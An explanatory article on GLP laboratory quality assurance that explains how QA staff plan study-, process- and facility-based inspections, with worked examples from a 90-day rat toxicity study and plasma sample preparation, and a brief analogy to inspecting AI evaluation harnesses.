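# Study-based, facility-based and process-based inspections in laboratory quality assurance

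## Who inspects GLP laboratory work, and against what

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a quality system for laboratories that test chemicals, medicines and similar products for safety. It governs how they plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report their studies. Companies need these studies to register or license a product, and the regulator who reads the results may never have visited the laboratory. GLP therefore requires each laboratory to have quality assurance (QA) staff who take no part in a study and inspect the work against the rules. They can inspect one study, a procedure that many studies share, or the premises and systems that every study relies on.

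The international rules are the Principles of GLP, set by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 industrialised countries. The Principles are an annex to the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), and countries write them into national law.

### Which studies GLP covers, and why other countries accept them

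GLP applies to non-clinical studies, meaning experiments that do not use human subjects. In these studies, a laboratory examines a substance (the "test item") to learn about its properties or safety, and intends to submit the data to a regulator. The substance may be a medicine, pesticide, cosmetic, veterinary drug, food or feed additive, or industrial chemical. The work may take place in a laboratory, greenhouse or field.

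GLP covers a fairly narrow part of a medicine's development. TDR, a tropical-disease programme of the United Nations Development Programme, the World Bank and the World Health Organization, published the *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001) for laboratories in developing countries. The handbook divides drug development into four stages. The first is discovery, in which a company may screen tens of thousands of compounds, and no regulatory standard covers it. GLP applies to the second, in which toxicologists test a candidate drug for safety. The third consists of trials in people, which follow a separate standard, good clinical practice. The fourth begins once the drug is on the market.

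The case for a common standard is partly commercial. Under the 1981 Decision, each member country must accept safety data from any other member country if the laboratory followed the GLP Principles and the OECD's Test Guidelines, a collection of more than 160 agreed test methods. Some non-member countries have also joined the arrangement. A company that sells a pesticide in a dozen of these countries does not have to repeat the same rat study for each one. A 2019 estimate put the saving to governments and industry at more than €309 million a year.

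The receiving country must accept the study as evidence, but its regulators interpret the results for themselves, and each country still decides which data it requires. A Test Guideline describes how to carry out a particular kind of test, while GLP, which QA inspects against, covers the organisation around the test and the resulting records.

### The documents that set the standard

A GLP inspection compares what people did with a defined standard. The OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022), the current international guidance on QA, defines verification as looking for discrepancies between the two. The Principles supply part of the standard, and much of the rest comes from documents that the laboratory writes for itself.

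The study plan (called the protocol in US rules) sets out the purpose and design of one study before the work begins. It specifies the test item, the test method and, where applicable, the dose levels, the frequency and duration of dosing, the measurements and the statistical methods. The study formally starts on the day the study director signs the plan. After that, any intended change, such as adding a blood sample on day 14, requires an amendment that the study director must justify, sign and date. A deviation is an unintended departure from the plan, such as a technician forgetting to take a scheduled blood sample. The study director must describe and explain the deviation and assess its effect on the study.

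Standard operating procedures (SOPs) are written instructions for tasks that a study plan does not normally spell out, such as calibrating a balance, labelling a specimen or backing up a computer. Management approves each SOP, and every work area must have the current version immediately available. The laboratory must keep a historical file of all versions so that people can tell, years later, which instruction a technician was following.

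Raw data are the original records of what staff observed, or verified copies of them, such as a handwritten weight, an instrument's output or a photograph. Staff must record each entry directly, promptly and legibly, and sign or initial and date it. A correction must leave the earlier entry readable and give a reason. Computer systems must keep an audit trail that serves the same purpose. These rules matter to QA because its last task in any study is to confirm that the final report reflects the raw data, which it cannot do if someone has overwritten the originals.

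The master schedule is a running list of the laboratory's studies, which management keeps to track them and judge the workload. QA must have access to an up-to-date copy and uses it to plan inspections, though nobody measures conduct against it. Without a copy, an inspector would know only about the studies that someone had mentioned.

### Management, the study director and QA

Test facility management means the people with formal authority over the laboratory. They must provide enough qualified staff, suitable premises and equipment, approved SOPs and a QA programme with named personnel. They also appoint a study director for each study before it begins.

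The study director is one person, whom the Principles describe as the single point of study control. He or she approves the study plan, sees that staff follow it, and signs the final report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. The study director must also indicate how far the study complied with GLP.

QA's job is to assure management that the laboratory complies with GLP. Its staff check that each study plan contains what GLP requires, carry out inspections, and compare the final report with the raw data. They promptly report their findings in writing to management and the study director. Finally, they sign the final report's QA statement, which lists the inspections, their dates and the dates QA reported the results.

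In GLP, QA does not approve deviations or rule on whether resources are adequate, and it may not correct or modify raw data. When an inspector finds a fault, the study director decides on the correction, and QA then evaluates whether the proposed remedy complies with GLP. This may surprise readers who know other quality standards, such as the ISO 9000 series or good manufacturing practice for medicines, where "quality assurance" has a different meaning. The restriction keeps inspectors from having to inspect their own decisions, as they would if they approved a deviation and later inspected the study's final report.

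QA staff must also be independent of the work they inspect. The 1997 text of the Principles requires them to answer directly to management and take no part in the conduct of the study they assure. The OECD's 2022 guidance more explicitly bars an inspector from holding any role in the inspected study, whether as study director, study staff or management. It also prohibits any line of command between inspector and inspected, in either direction, so a section head and her technicians cannot inspect each other's work.

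QA independence can be difficult to arrange in a small laboratory, so the guidance allows some flexibility. Management must make at least one person responsible for coordinating QA, but the post may be part-time. A chemist who works on studies in one department may inspect studies in another, provided those studies are unconnected to her own and she reports directly to management in her QA role. Someone else must inspect her studies. A laboratory may also hire outside QA staff, but the final report must disclose their affiliation. If QA staff take on extra duties, such as looking after the SOPs or the calibration of equipment, management must find another independent person to inspect those duties.

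These arrangements separate QA from the study but not from the laboratory, since the managers who receive the inspection reports also appoint the inspectors and set their resources. Independent scrutiny of the laboratory therefore has to come from outside it.

### Quality control, internal inspection and the government inspector

Three kinds of checking go on in a GLP laboratory, and their names invite confusion.

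Quality control (QC) is routine checking done as part of the work itself. For example, a second technician recalculates a dose or compares the body weights in a spreadsheet with those on the original sheet. The study director, not QA, is responsible for QC. QA inspects QC as it does other activities, checking whether the second technician did the recalculation and recorded it as the SOP requires. Where QC works well, QA may take that into account when planning its own programme.

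QA inspection is also internal, but people outside the study carry it out. The OECD calls this work "inspection", while some national authorities call it an "audit" and reserve "inspection" for their own visits.

Government carries out the third kind of inspection. In the United Kingdom, this is the job of the GLP Monitoring Authority (GLPMA), part of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to MHRA's *Good laboratory practice (GLP) for safety tests on chemicals*, a laboratory that joins the national programme first receives an inspection of its systems and premises, and can then expect another every 12 to 30 months, normally with at least ten working days' notice. The inspectors review the quality systems and facilities, and audit a selection of finished and continuing studies. They can also visit at short notice or unannounced, and they carry out special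 inspections after a whistleblower's allegation or a suspicion of fraud. Any regulator, British or foreign, can ask the authority to audit a study it has received.

Government inspectors can impose sanctions that QA cannot. The British authority grades each deficiency as critical, major or other. A critical deficiency can mean that a study's data are unreliable, or that several major failings together indicate a systemic failure of quality assurance. In serious cases the authority can suspend a laboratory from the programme or remove the GLP status of particular studies, and it refers possible offences for investigation.

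The OECD does not let a laboratory count a monitoring authority's inspection as an internal one or use it to replace, for instance, QA's own inspection of the facility. This rule is sensible because up to 30 months can pass between the authority's visits, so a four-week study can begin and end without a government inspector seeing it. The laboratory may still use the authority's findings to decide where its own QA should focus.

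Management must also verify that the QA programme itself works, and may not rely on outside audits alone to do so. GLPMA, the British authority, reports in its guidance on auditing QA that its inspectors have been raising deficiencies in QA during routine visits.

### The three types of inspection

QA's own inspections divide into three types:

- A study-based inspection examines activities that belong directly to the conduct of a specific study.
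- A process-based inspection examines, on a schedule and independently of any specific study, a procedure that staff repeat very often.
- A facility-based inspection examines, on a schedule, the premises, equipment, support services and general systems of the laboratory.

A laboratory might give test items to rats by stomach tube in forty studies a year. In a study-based inspection, the QA inspector takes the plan for one study, goes to the animal room on a dosing day and checks that the technicians dose that study's rats as the plan prescribes. Dosing is likely to be one of the study's critical phases, the procedures that must be done correctly for the study to be valid. In a process-based inspection, the inspector watches a dosing session in whichever study is running that week to learn how the laboratory doses rats in general. In a facility-based inspection, the inspector would check the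 balances' calibration records, the maintenance of the animal rooms and the technicians' training files, and might not watch any dosing.

Each type of inspection catches faults that the others can miss. Suppose study 17 calls for half the usual dose volume and a technician gives the usual one out of habit. A study-based inspector with the plan of study 17 will notice, but an inspector watching the same technician dose the rats of study 22 will see nothing wrong. If all the technicians have stopped wiping the tube between animals, although the SOP requires it, one well-timed process-based inspection exposes a fault that affects all forty studies. If a balance has missed its last two calibrations, a facility-based inspection can find this most quickly by checking the calibration log.

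These types of inspection can overlap. An inspector who is in the animal room for study 17 can also check the balance's calibration label, and the OECD's guidance expressly allows an inspection of one study to cover equipment and staff qualifications.

### From the 1981 Principles to the 2022 guidance

An international group of experts drew up the first Principles in 1979 and 1980, and the OECD Council adopted them with the 1981 Decision. A second group revised them in 1995 and 1996, and the Council adopted the revised version in 1997. This version is still current. It names the three types of inspection but does not define them, so each laboratory specifies them in its QA procedures.

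The OECD gave fuller advice in a numbered series of documents. The 1999 revision of consensus document No. 4, which covers QA, remained current for more than twenty years. National practice changed in the meantime. MHRA's *Risk-based GLP quality assurance programme* (2015) announced British guidance to help laboratories apply modern risk assessment methods to QA, and the European Commission issued its own guidance in 2017.

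Document No. 23, the 2022 guidance, replaced No. 4. French and British officials led the drafting group, and its sections on risk draw heavily on the British and European texts. The main addition is the risk-based approach, in which a laboratory matches the type, frequency and depth of inspection to the threat an activity poses to compliance. The document also brings together answers and advice from earlier OECD papers on short-term studies, work at several sites, computer systems and data integrity.

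### Evaluation runs, harnesses and graders

Companies that build the most capable AI models also test them before release. GLP does not cover this testing, but inspecting it poses a similar problem. The basic unit is the evaluation run, which is one attempt by a model at one test task under recorded settings. Software called a harness gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then scores the run. Ten attempts at each of 400 tasks make 4,000 runs, too many for anyone to watch each one as a QA inspector watches a dosing session. Many runs may share the same harness and the same few graders, so a fault in the harness can spoil thousands of scores, while a mistake in the wording of a single task spoils ten. An inspector with limited hours has to divide them between particular evaluations, recurring steps such as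 grading, and the shared software, much as a GLP laboratory has to divide inspections between its studies, processes and facility.

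## Study-based inspections: choosing and checking critical phases

Study-based inspection follows one study from its plan to its final report, and QA has to choose which parts of the work in between to watch. A common safety test, in which technicians dose rats by mouth every day for 90 days, illustrates these choices.

### Checking the study plan

QA checks that the study plan is complete, clear and consistent. If the text schedules blood sampling for day 90 but the timetable says day 91, the technicians will deviate from part of the plan whichever day they choose. The OECD recommends that QA do this check before the study begins, or at least before the experimental work starts. At that stage the study director can still fix a fault by rewriting a line.

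The laboratory describes the check in an SOP, and QA documents the result. In some laboratories QA also signs the plan, although TDR notes that the signature is not mandatory. QA keeps a copy of the approved plan at least until the study ends. For short, standardised tests, a laboratory may write one general plan and a brief supplement for each study. QA can check the general plan periodically, but it checks every supplement.

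Amendments need the same check. Charles River Laboratories' *Repeated Dose 90-Day Oral Toxicity Study with MTDID 7831* (2017) reports a rat study that the contract laboratory carried out in the Netherlands for the manufacturer 3M. According to its QA statement, QA checked the plan on 17 February 2016, eight days before the first dose, and five of the seven amendments between 30 March and 2 June, during the animal work. It checked the other two, numbers 4 and 7, on 17 January 2017, more than six months after that work had ended. Such a delay does little harm if an amendment concerns only the report, but if it changes the treatment of the animals, the inspector reads it too late to stop staff from following an unclear instruction.

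### What makes a phase critical

The OECD defines critical phases as "individual, defined procedures or activities" on whose correct execution the quality, validity and reliability of a study, or its conformity to GLP in general, critically depends. A study can have several. QA should weigh three considerations together when identifying them:

- Some procedures must go right for the study to be valid and reliable. QA should inspect these in every study.
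- A procedure may be new to the laboratory, or staff may rarely perform it. QA should inspect it in each study until it has become routine.
- The test item may be unusual in its nature or physical state.

To identify critical phases, it is more practical for QA to ask how new a procedure is to the laboratory than whether the study's validity depends on it, because the second question almost repeats the definition. A simple task that is new to the laboratory usually deserves an inspection, while a complex one that staff have performed for years with few problems may need very few inspections. The UK GLP Monitoring Authority's *Guidance for GLP facilities* (2015) adds that critical phases differ in risk, since some are fairly routine and others need specialist skill. The authority leaves each laboratory to define and justify how it identifies them.

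QA chooses which critical phases to inspect, because a study director who chose them would be deciding which parts of her own work to open to inspection. QA staff may not know a technique well enough to see where it can go wrong, so they consult her. In its 2022 guidance, the OECD recommends in one passage that QA discuss the critical phases with the study director, but in another it calls cooperation with her or another technical expert essential. The stronger wording makes more sense for specialised work, where an inspector choosing alone might pick the phase that is easiest to follow.

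Critical phases can include steps that involve no measurement, such as study set-up, which both the OECD and the British authority give as an example. In a rat study, set-up includes assigning the animals to dose groups at random. If a technician instead fills the control cages with the first rats she can catch, the groups may differ before dosing begins. The study director may then be unable to tell whether a difference at the end came from the chemical or from how the technician picked the rats.

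### Choosing what to inspect in a 90-day rat study

The OECD's *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025), known as Test Guideline 408, sets out the standard design. A laboratory gives a chemical daily for at least 90 days to at least three groups of rats, each at a different dose, and keeps a control group that receives none. Each group has at least ten males and ten females, so the smallest full design uses 80 rats. The study should show which organs the chemical damages and estimate the highest dose that causes no adverse effect, which helps set safety limits for people.

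Suppose that a laboratory runs several of these studies a year. Its technicians are experienced and the test item is stable and dissolves in water, but the laboratory has only recently begun to measure thyroid hormones. It doses by gavage, meaning through a tube into the stomach. QA could reasonably choose as follows:

| Phase | What staff do | Inspect in this study? |
|---|---|---|
| Study set-up | Assign healthy rats to groups at random, number each one and arrange the cages | Yes |
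| Dose preparation | Dissolve the chemical at each concentration and send samples for analysis | No, use process-based inspection |
| Dosing | Give each rat one dose a day, adjusted to its weight | Yes, in the first week and again later |
| Observations | Look for illness every day, and weigh the rats and their food every week | No separate visit |
| Blood sampling | Take blood at the end for cell counts, chemistry and hormones | Yes |
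| Necropsy | Open each body, examine and weigh the organs, and preserve tissues | Yes |
| Histopathology | Examine thin sections of tissue under a microscope | Records and pathology report only |
| Final report | Describe the methods, results and conclusions | Yes, in every study |

QA attends the set-up because the laboratory cannot repeat it once dosing has begun. Under the test guideline, each rat's starting weight should be within 20% of the mean for its sex, and staff should arrange the cages to minimize the effect of their position. An inspector can check the weights later from the records, but must be in the room to see whether staff put each rat in its assigned cage.

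Dosing errors can be equally hard to detect afterwards, since a rat that received its neighbour's dose may look normal the next day. The technician must calculate the volume from the animal's weight and stay within 1 ml per 100 g, or 2 ml for a water-based solution. Gavage can also injure the animal, and two of the 100 rats in the Charles River Laboratories study died in gavage accidents. Three others died of undetermined causes, one of them at the lowest dose, 100 mg/kg. The laboratory judged this death unrelated to the chemical and set the no-effect level at that dose. That conclusion would be weaker if there were reason to doubt the dosing records.

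An inspection in the first week can catch a faulty technique before technicians repeat it for three months. A second inspection is most useful after something has changed. Charles River stopped dosing its highest-dose group on day 31 because the animals were ill, and resumed on day 35 at 600 mg/kg instead of 1,000 mg/kg. Its QA staff watched dosing on the first day of treatment, but the QA statement lists no study-based inspection of dosing after the change.

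Dose preparation matters as much as dosing, but chemical analysis provides a second check on it. Charles River analysed its preparations three times for accuracy, evenness and stability, and its QA covered this work with a process-based inspection. According to the OECD's answers to frequently asked questions, if a laboratory does not determine these properties, the study director has to report a GLP deviation and assess its effect. If an unusual test item formed a suspension that settled within minutes, a good analysis in the morning would reveal little about the dose the last rat received, so QA should watch both the mixing and the dosing.

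Staff observe the rats so often that one poor observation rarely spoils a study, and an inspector who has come for the dosing can also check that day's observation records. The OECD guideline includes tests of reflexes, grip and movement from week 11 onwards, but a laboratory may omit them if the daily observations have shown no problems of this kind. QA therefore has little reason to use one of its few visits on these tests, unless the chemical is a suspected nerve poison.

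Blood sampling is worth inspecting in this laboratory because the hormone work is new. Thyroid hormone levels vary with the time of day and with stress, so staff need to take samples at comparable times and avoid upsetting the animals. Charles River's study shows that timing can also affect ordinary blood tests. On 27 May 2016, staff took blood from the control females but not from the treated females, and they killed both sets four days later. By then the controls had fewer red blood cells, more immature ones and heavier spleens because their bodies were replacing the lost blood, so the treated females differed from them for a reason unrelated to the chemical. The laboratory explained this in the report. QA inspected the necropsy and the handling of specimens on 31 May, but the QA statement lists no visit on 27 May. An inspector present that day with the study plan could have asked why staff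 were taking blood from only one group.

Nobody can repeat a necropsy. Staff weigh about a dozen organs from each rat, most of them quickly so that the tissue does not dry out, and preserve more than 30 tissues. If a technician puts a kidney in the wrong jar, the pathologist will attribute its condition to the wrong animal.

Errors in histopathology are easier to correct because the slides are kept and a second pathologist can reread them. The QA inspector can trace some specimens from the animal to the slide and compare the pathologist's report with the underlying records, but she does not judge whether a liver cell is diseased.

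These omissions are acceptable only if QA covers the same work at other times. If a laboratory does not inspect every experimental phase in each study, the OECD expects it to plan inspections so that it inspects every type of phase within a defined period.

### What the inspector checks on the spot

TDR advises the inspector to read the study plan, the relevant SOPs and the results of past inspections before she visits. She usually agrees the date with the study director. TDR acknowledges arguments for and against unannounced visits. An unannounced visit gives a better view of ordinary habits, but the inspector may arrive when nobody is doing the work she needs to see.

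In the animal room, she verifies that the study plan, its amendments and the relevant SOPs are available where the work takes place, and that staff follow them. She can also watch how they record raw data. If a technician writes the weights on a paper towel and copies them out later, the form may look the same as one he filled in directly. She can also check training, equipment and the care of the animals. A checklist helps her remember these points, but TDR warns that it can also cause her to miss something unexpected. If she sees a rat receive the wrong dose, she should point it out immediately.

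QA staff need enough technical knowledge to recognise such errors. The OECD expects them to have training relevant to the critical phases they inspect, and recommends that they seek specialist support when their own knowledge is insufficient.

The OECD considers physical presence essential, both for witnessing the work and for communicating with the people doing it. A camera shows only part of the scene, while an inspector in the room can look at the second technician or ask why a cage is out of place. QA may consider video calls and similar methods in exceptional situations, such as a health and safety restriction or an emergency covered by the laboratory's business continuity plan. The laboratory must then assess the risks fully and ensure that remote observation gives a similar level of oversight. The study or QA records must also contain enough detail to reconstruct the activities, so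 that QA can show its method was adequate.

### Inspecting the raw data and final report

QA should inspect every final report for which the laboratory claims GLP compliance. The OECD recommends waiting until staff have gathered all the raw data and finished their quality control, and the study director has dealt with the sponsor's comments and plans no more major changes. The inspection must establish whether:

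- staff carried out the study according to the plan, its amendments and the SOPs, and documented any deviations and their impact;
- the report describes the methods and SOPs accurately;
- the results reflect the raw data accurately and completely;
- the report contains everything that GLP and the study plan require;
- the report is unambiguous;
- accurate records and raw data support the events it describes.

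QA can start checking the raw data long before the final draft, for instance during a dosing visit, and finish once that draft is ready. It looks closely at changes to the data, particularly those made well after the original entry, and reviews the audit trail for electronic records. TDR notes that a full audit does not mean checking every figure. The inspector examines enough to be satisfied that the report is faithful, and a laboratory with a very large volume of data may set sampling rules.

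The pathologist and other specialists may write their own sections of the report, which QA can inspect separately. If the study director changes the report after QA has inspected it, she must tell QA, which decides whether to inspect it again before signing the QA statement.

### Reporting and answering the findings

The inspector might see a technician dose ten rats and then record all ten doses from memory. Her formal written report goes to the study director and management, but if the practice could jeopardise the study's compliance, the OECD strongly recommends that she tell them before the report is ready.

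The study director has to respond to the findings by choosing a correction, proposing a date for it, and assessing whether the late entries affect the validity of the study. She might have the technician record each dose as he gives it and explain the earlier entries in the study file. If the remedy requires a second technician or a new SOP, management should approve it. QA then reviews the remedy and checks that every finding has a response. The laboratory can also have an SOP for settling disagreements between QA and the people it inspects.

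QA's reports are internal documents. Government inspectors may need to see some of them to check that QA is working properly, but the OECD says inspectors must never use them as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. According to TDR, this restraint encourages QA to report honestly, without fear of damaging the laboratory's reputation.

### How much of the study QA sees

Two dosing visits in a 90-day study cover about 2% of the dosing days. If technicians make a mistake on five of the 90 days, two visits on randomly chosen days have about an 11% chance of including at least one of those days. The chance rises to about 75% if they make the mistake on half the days. Study-based inspection is therefore better at finding bad habits than occasional lapses, though technicians may avoid even a habitual mistake while an inspector is watching.

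The raw data partly make up for this because they cover all 90 days. An inspector can check them for a missed dose, or for a volume that does not match the rat's weight, but cannot tell from them whether a technician gave the wrong volume and wrote down the right one.

Choosing critical phases well makes a small number of visits more useful, but the choice depends on judgement. The OECD and the UK GLP Monitoring Authority both acknowledge that an "appropriate" level of oversight is subjective and varies with a study's length and complexity. Neither sets a minimum number of visits for a 90-day study, so one laboratory could watch dosing once and another five times, and each could defend its choice.

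The laboratory's written criteria constrain QA to some extent, because government inspectors check whether QA has monitored critical phases according to the laboratory's own policies. They also check whether QA's inspections are frequent enough. The first check is fairly objective, since an inspector can compare the policy with the dates of the visits. The second requires much the same judgement that QA made when it planned them.

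## Process-based inspections: sampling work that recurs across studies

QA did not inspect dose preparation specifically for the 90-day rat study because it inspects that work on a separate schedule. Technicians prepare doses for one study or another nearly every day, using the same procedure. An inspector who watches one session therefore learns something about the doses they prepare for the rest of the month, though how much depends on how similar the sessions are.

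### Which activities qualify

The OECD intends process-based inspection for activities that staff perform in much the same way each time, and so often that inspecting them in every study would be inefficient or impractical. Its examples are giving a test item to a defined species by a defined route, collecting specimens, inoculating cell lines and preparing samples. By this definition, dosing rats by stomach tube is one process and dosing rabbits through the skin is another.

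An activity can be frequent without being repetitive. A laboratory may carry out a necropsy every week, but if each study requires a different set of tissues, an inspector who watches one necropsy learns little about whether staff will collect the right tissues in the next. Staff may also follow the same written procedure only twice a year and forget parts of it in between.

The case for process-based inspections is strongest for short studies. The OECD's *The Application of the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice to Short-Term Studies* (1999) includes measuring a chemical's melting point or vapour pressure among its examples. These studies typically take no more than a working week, and their results are easy to repeat. QA would need to make 200 visits a year to see every study at a laboratory that measures 200 melting points annually. The OECD allows process-based inspections to cover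 a whole study type of this kind, provided that QA's SOPs specify the inspection frequency and ensure that QA inspects every such process regularly.

Many activities are less clear-cut, and the OECD and the UK GLP Monitoring Authority acknowledge that the choice of inspection type is open to interpretation. QA makes this choice with study directors or other staff, and the UK GLP Monitoring Authority requires a sound rationale for it. According to an MHRA inspector, the lack of detail in the GLP Principles about the three types of inspection had caused confusion for years and, in some cases, compliance problems. A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by writing down its criteria for process-based inspections, for example that a process must follow a single SOP and take place at least twice a month.

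### Moving an activity into the programme and out again

QA should inspect a new or infrequent activity in each study until the activity has become routine and repetitive, and QA is confident that staff perform it in compliance with GLP. In the laboratory that had only recently begun to measure thyroid hormones, blood sampling for hormones may well be routine after ten studies. But if staff took the samples at the wrong time of day in three of the ten, QA has no grounds for confidence and should keep inspecting the work study by study.

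The OECD allows even a complex technique into the programme if staff have performed it with very few problems, but neither the OECD nor the British authority specifies how many good inspections are enough. A laboratory might require five in a row without a significant finding, spread over at least three technicians. But staff who made a mistake on one occasion in five would still have about a one-in-three chance of five clean inspections. QA should therefore also look at the deviations that study directors have recorded and the errors that quality control has caught, since these cover many more occasions than QA can attend.

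Moving an activity to process-based inspection too early can leave studies with too little inspection, which British inspectors treat as a serious failing. Both critical deficiencies in MHRA's *GLP inspection metrics 2014* (2016) concerned insufficient QA monitoring of individual studies, although MHRA judged them to be isolated cases. Goodwin and Connaughton's *GLP Regulatory Update* (2021) lists 13 critical deficiencies from 43 MHRA inspections in 2019–2020, including one for inadequate QA coverage of ongoing studies. These accounts do not establish whether the laboratories had relied too heavily on process-based inspection, but they do show that a QA department cannot assume its general programme will make up for gaps in the inspection of a particular study.

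The OECD has no explicit rule for returning an activity to study-based inspection, but the entry conditions imply one. QA should consider the move when:

- a new instrument, technique or substantially revised SOP has made the activity different from the one QA came to trust;
- staff now perform it rarely, or have resumed it after a long gap;
- an inspection has exposed a serious fault, or deviations and quality control errors have become more common;
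- experienced staff have left, or a larger workload has brought in people who are new to the task.

The OECD says that a laboratory reviewing its risks can consider changes such as new techniques, changes in key personnel and a larger volume of work. The review need not lead back to study-based inspection. If one of six technicians leaves, for example, a process-based inspection of her replacement may be enough. But if the laboratory replaces hand pipetting with a robot, nearly everything the inspector saw before is out of date, and QA should treat the work as new.

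QA can also inspect a process separately for one study and still cover the other studies with process-based inspections. For example, a test item that clings to plastic tubes may need special handling even though the laboratory prepares its other samples in the usual way. QA can inspect the preparation of that test item's samples as a critical phase of the study.

### Planning inspections of sample preparation

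Suppose a laboratory runs 30 animal studies a year in which it measures how much of a chemical has reached the blood. Twelve are 28-day rat studies, eight are 90-day rat studies, six use dogs and four use rabbits. In every study, technicians freeze the plasma, the liquid part of the blood. They later thaw it, mix it, measure out a small volume, add a solvent to remove the proteins, spin the tube in a centrifuge and transfer the clear liquid to a vial for analysis.

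QA begins by listing recurring activities. The master schedule shows which kinds of study the laboratory runs and how often, and the SOPs show what staff do in each. QA can then specify in its own SOPs which experimental phases process-based inspections may cover.

The next step is to group activities that are common to several types of study. The UK GLP Monitoring Authority calls it a common misconception that process-based inspections must be specific to a study type. If sample preparation is very similar in the 28-day, 90-day, dog and rabbit studies, one inspection programme can cover it for all four. The same advice appears in the EU GLP Working Group's *Risk-based QA programmes* (2017) and the OECD's 2022 guidance, but both drew on the British text and so add little independent support.

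Grouping saves a good deal of time. Inspecting sample preparation once in each study would take 30 visits a year, and inspecting it quarterly for each study type would take 16. A common programme with two visits a quarter takes eight, and QA can use some of the time saved to watch more of the technicians. But the group should contain only the steps that the studies share. If the rabbit samples need an extra dilution, an inspector who watches rat samples will not see it, so QA has to cover the dilution separately.

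QA then sets a schedule and documents its reasons for the frequency, which depends partly on how a process failure would affect compliance. The schedule should specify technicians and rooms as well as months, because QA could otherwise make every visit on time but observe only the same two people.

The inspector watches one batch from thawing to the final vial and compares the work with the SOP and the study plan for those samples. She can also examine records from batches that QA did not watch, since the OECD allows QA to review raw data during process-based inspections. Her notes should identify the technician, the equipment, the SOP version and the study, because anyone who later relies on the inspection needs to know what it covered.

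The inspector reports the results to management and all relevant study directors, including those whose samples she did not see. The OECD expects QA to tell everyone responsible for a study that uses the inspected process about any significant findings. QA records when it sent each report.

An inspection that finds no problems can support many studies. Under the UK GLPMA's guidance on QA statements (2022), if a routine study depends on process-based inspections, its QA statement must list the relevant ones, usually those done during the study's experimental work or shortly before or after it. An inspection on 12 March could therefore appear in the QA statements of a dozen studies. Each entry must name the activity inspected, such as "sample preparation", because "study conduct" would be too vague. If study-based inspections have covered all of a study's key activities, a general note that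 routine process-based inspections also took place is enough. Authorities disagree about whether a study may rely on process-based inspections alone for its experimental work.

### What a finding means for each study

Suppose the inspector sees a technician thaw a tube of plasma, tip it once and draw off liquid near the top. The SOP requires thorough mixing because thawed plasma can separate into layers, with less of the chemical being measured near the surface. A sample from the top may therefore give a result that is too low. The technician says she learned the step from a colleague in January, and the training records show that he also taught two other people.

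The inspector has seen one faulty batch, but the fault may affect every study whose samples any of these four people have prepared. The laboratory has to find out how far the fault extends. The previous inspection provides a starting date for that search only if it covered the same people and the same step. If the inspector watched a fifth technician mix the tubes properly in February, that does not show whether these four were also doing it properly then.

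Each study director then has to decide what the finding means for her own study. Their answers may differ:

| Study | State of the samples | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 28-day rat study | Still in the freezer | Mix them properly; the results are unaffected |
| 90-day rat study | Analysed, with plasma left over | Analyse some again and compare the results |
| Dog study | Analysed, with no plasma left | Record the deviation and assess whether low results could change the conclusion |
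| Rabbit study | Final report already issued | Assess the results and amend the report if necessary |

The dog study is the hardest case because nobody can repeat the analysis. Its study director may be able to judge the size of the error from the control samples, which contain a known amount of the chemical and go through the same preparation as the animals' samples. If the technician thawed the controls in the same way and they still gave the right values, the error was probably small. If she prepared them fresh, the director can't use them to judge the effect of the mixing.

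If the rabbit study's report needs an amendment, QA must inspect the amendment and provide a revised or additional QA statement. Management is also involved in the response because retraining or a change to the SOP affects the whole laboratory. Without this coordination, four study directors might each write different instructions for the same bench staff.

### When one occasion represents the others

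According to the OECD, a key challenge is ensuring that what the inspector observes is representative of what actually occurs. If an inspector finds no problems with one batch, concluding that staff probably prepared the other batches correctly too requires that those batches were similar in the ways that matter. The inspection provides good evidence that staff prepared the inspected batch correctly, but much less evidence that the others were similar.

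As in study-based inspection, QA is more likely to notice a habit than an occasional lapse. To detect two swapped tubes, for example, the laboratory needs barcodes, quality control or a check of the affected study's records.

How QA chooses when to inspect a process affects what it can infer about the occasions it didn't inspect. The OECD's *Quality Assurance and GLP* (1999), which the 2022 guidance replaced, described process-based inspections as "generally performed on a random basis". The current definition refers instead to an approved schedule. A schedule makes QA less likely to neglect a process for a year, but if the inspector always comes on the first Monday of the quarter, staff can prepare. QA could schedule the quarter and the team in advance and choose the day at random.

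People are the most obvious source of variation. The OECD advises QA to consider how many operators perform an activity and how experienced each one is, since a beginner may pose more risk than an experienced colleague doing the same task. The UK GLPMA goes further and requires a process-based programme to cover all the areas and teams that carry out the work. For example, if a day shift and an evening shift both prepare samples, QA has to inspect both.

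The British rule refers to teams, so QA does not necessarily have to watch every individual, but it is still sensible to rotate through them. Random choice is useful for setting the day of the visit, but less so for choosing whom to watch in a small team. With six technicians and eight visits a year, an inspector who watches a different person each time will have seen all six in nine months. If she chose one at random on each visit, it would take about 22 months on average.

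Staff may also work differently when someone is watching. A technician who normally spins the tubes for five minutes may spin them for the full ten that the SOP requires when an inspector is present. More visits will not correct this, because each visit has the same effect. The inspector can, however, check records of work done when no one was watching. If the centrifuge log shows ten-minute runs on inspection days and five-minute runs on other days, it is better evidence of normal practice than what the inspector observed. Unannounced visits also work better in process-based than in study-based inspection, since someone is likely to be preparing samples on almost any day.

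An inspection's findings can become outdated if the process changes before the next inspection. Suppose QA inspects sample preparation on 10 January, the laboratory introduces a new type of filter on 1 February, and the next inspection is on 10 April. For more than two months, staff prepare samples with a filter that QA has never seen in use. If the filter traps some of the chemical, anyone relying on the January inspection will wrongly assume that sample preparation was sound for every study in that period. Management can prevent this by telling QA about changes before they take effect, so that QA can decide whether to bring the next inspection forward.

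Two departments may use the same name for different work. A toxicology department might remove proteins from blood plasma with a solvent, while an environmental department passes pond water through a cartridge to concentrate a pesticide. Both call this sample preparation, but QA cannot use a clean inspection of the plasma work to judge whether staff overload the cartridges. The UK GLP Monitoring Authority and the OECD both rule out using the risk in one area to guide the assessment of another if the two follow different procedures. The restriction also applies when the procedures match but the task is more critical in one area. For example, one department might use the results only to confirm that animals absorbed the chemical, while the other uses them to calculate a safety limit. The same small error matters far more in the second department, so QA should assess the risk there separately.

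## Facility-based inspections: premises, equipment and shared systems

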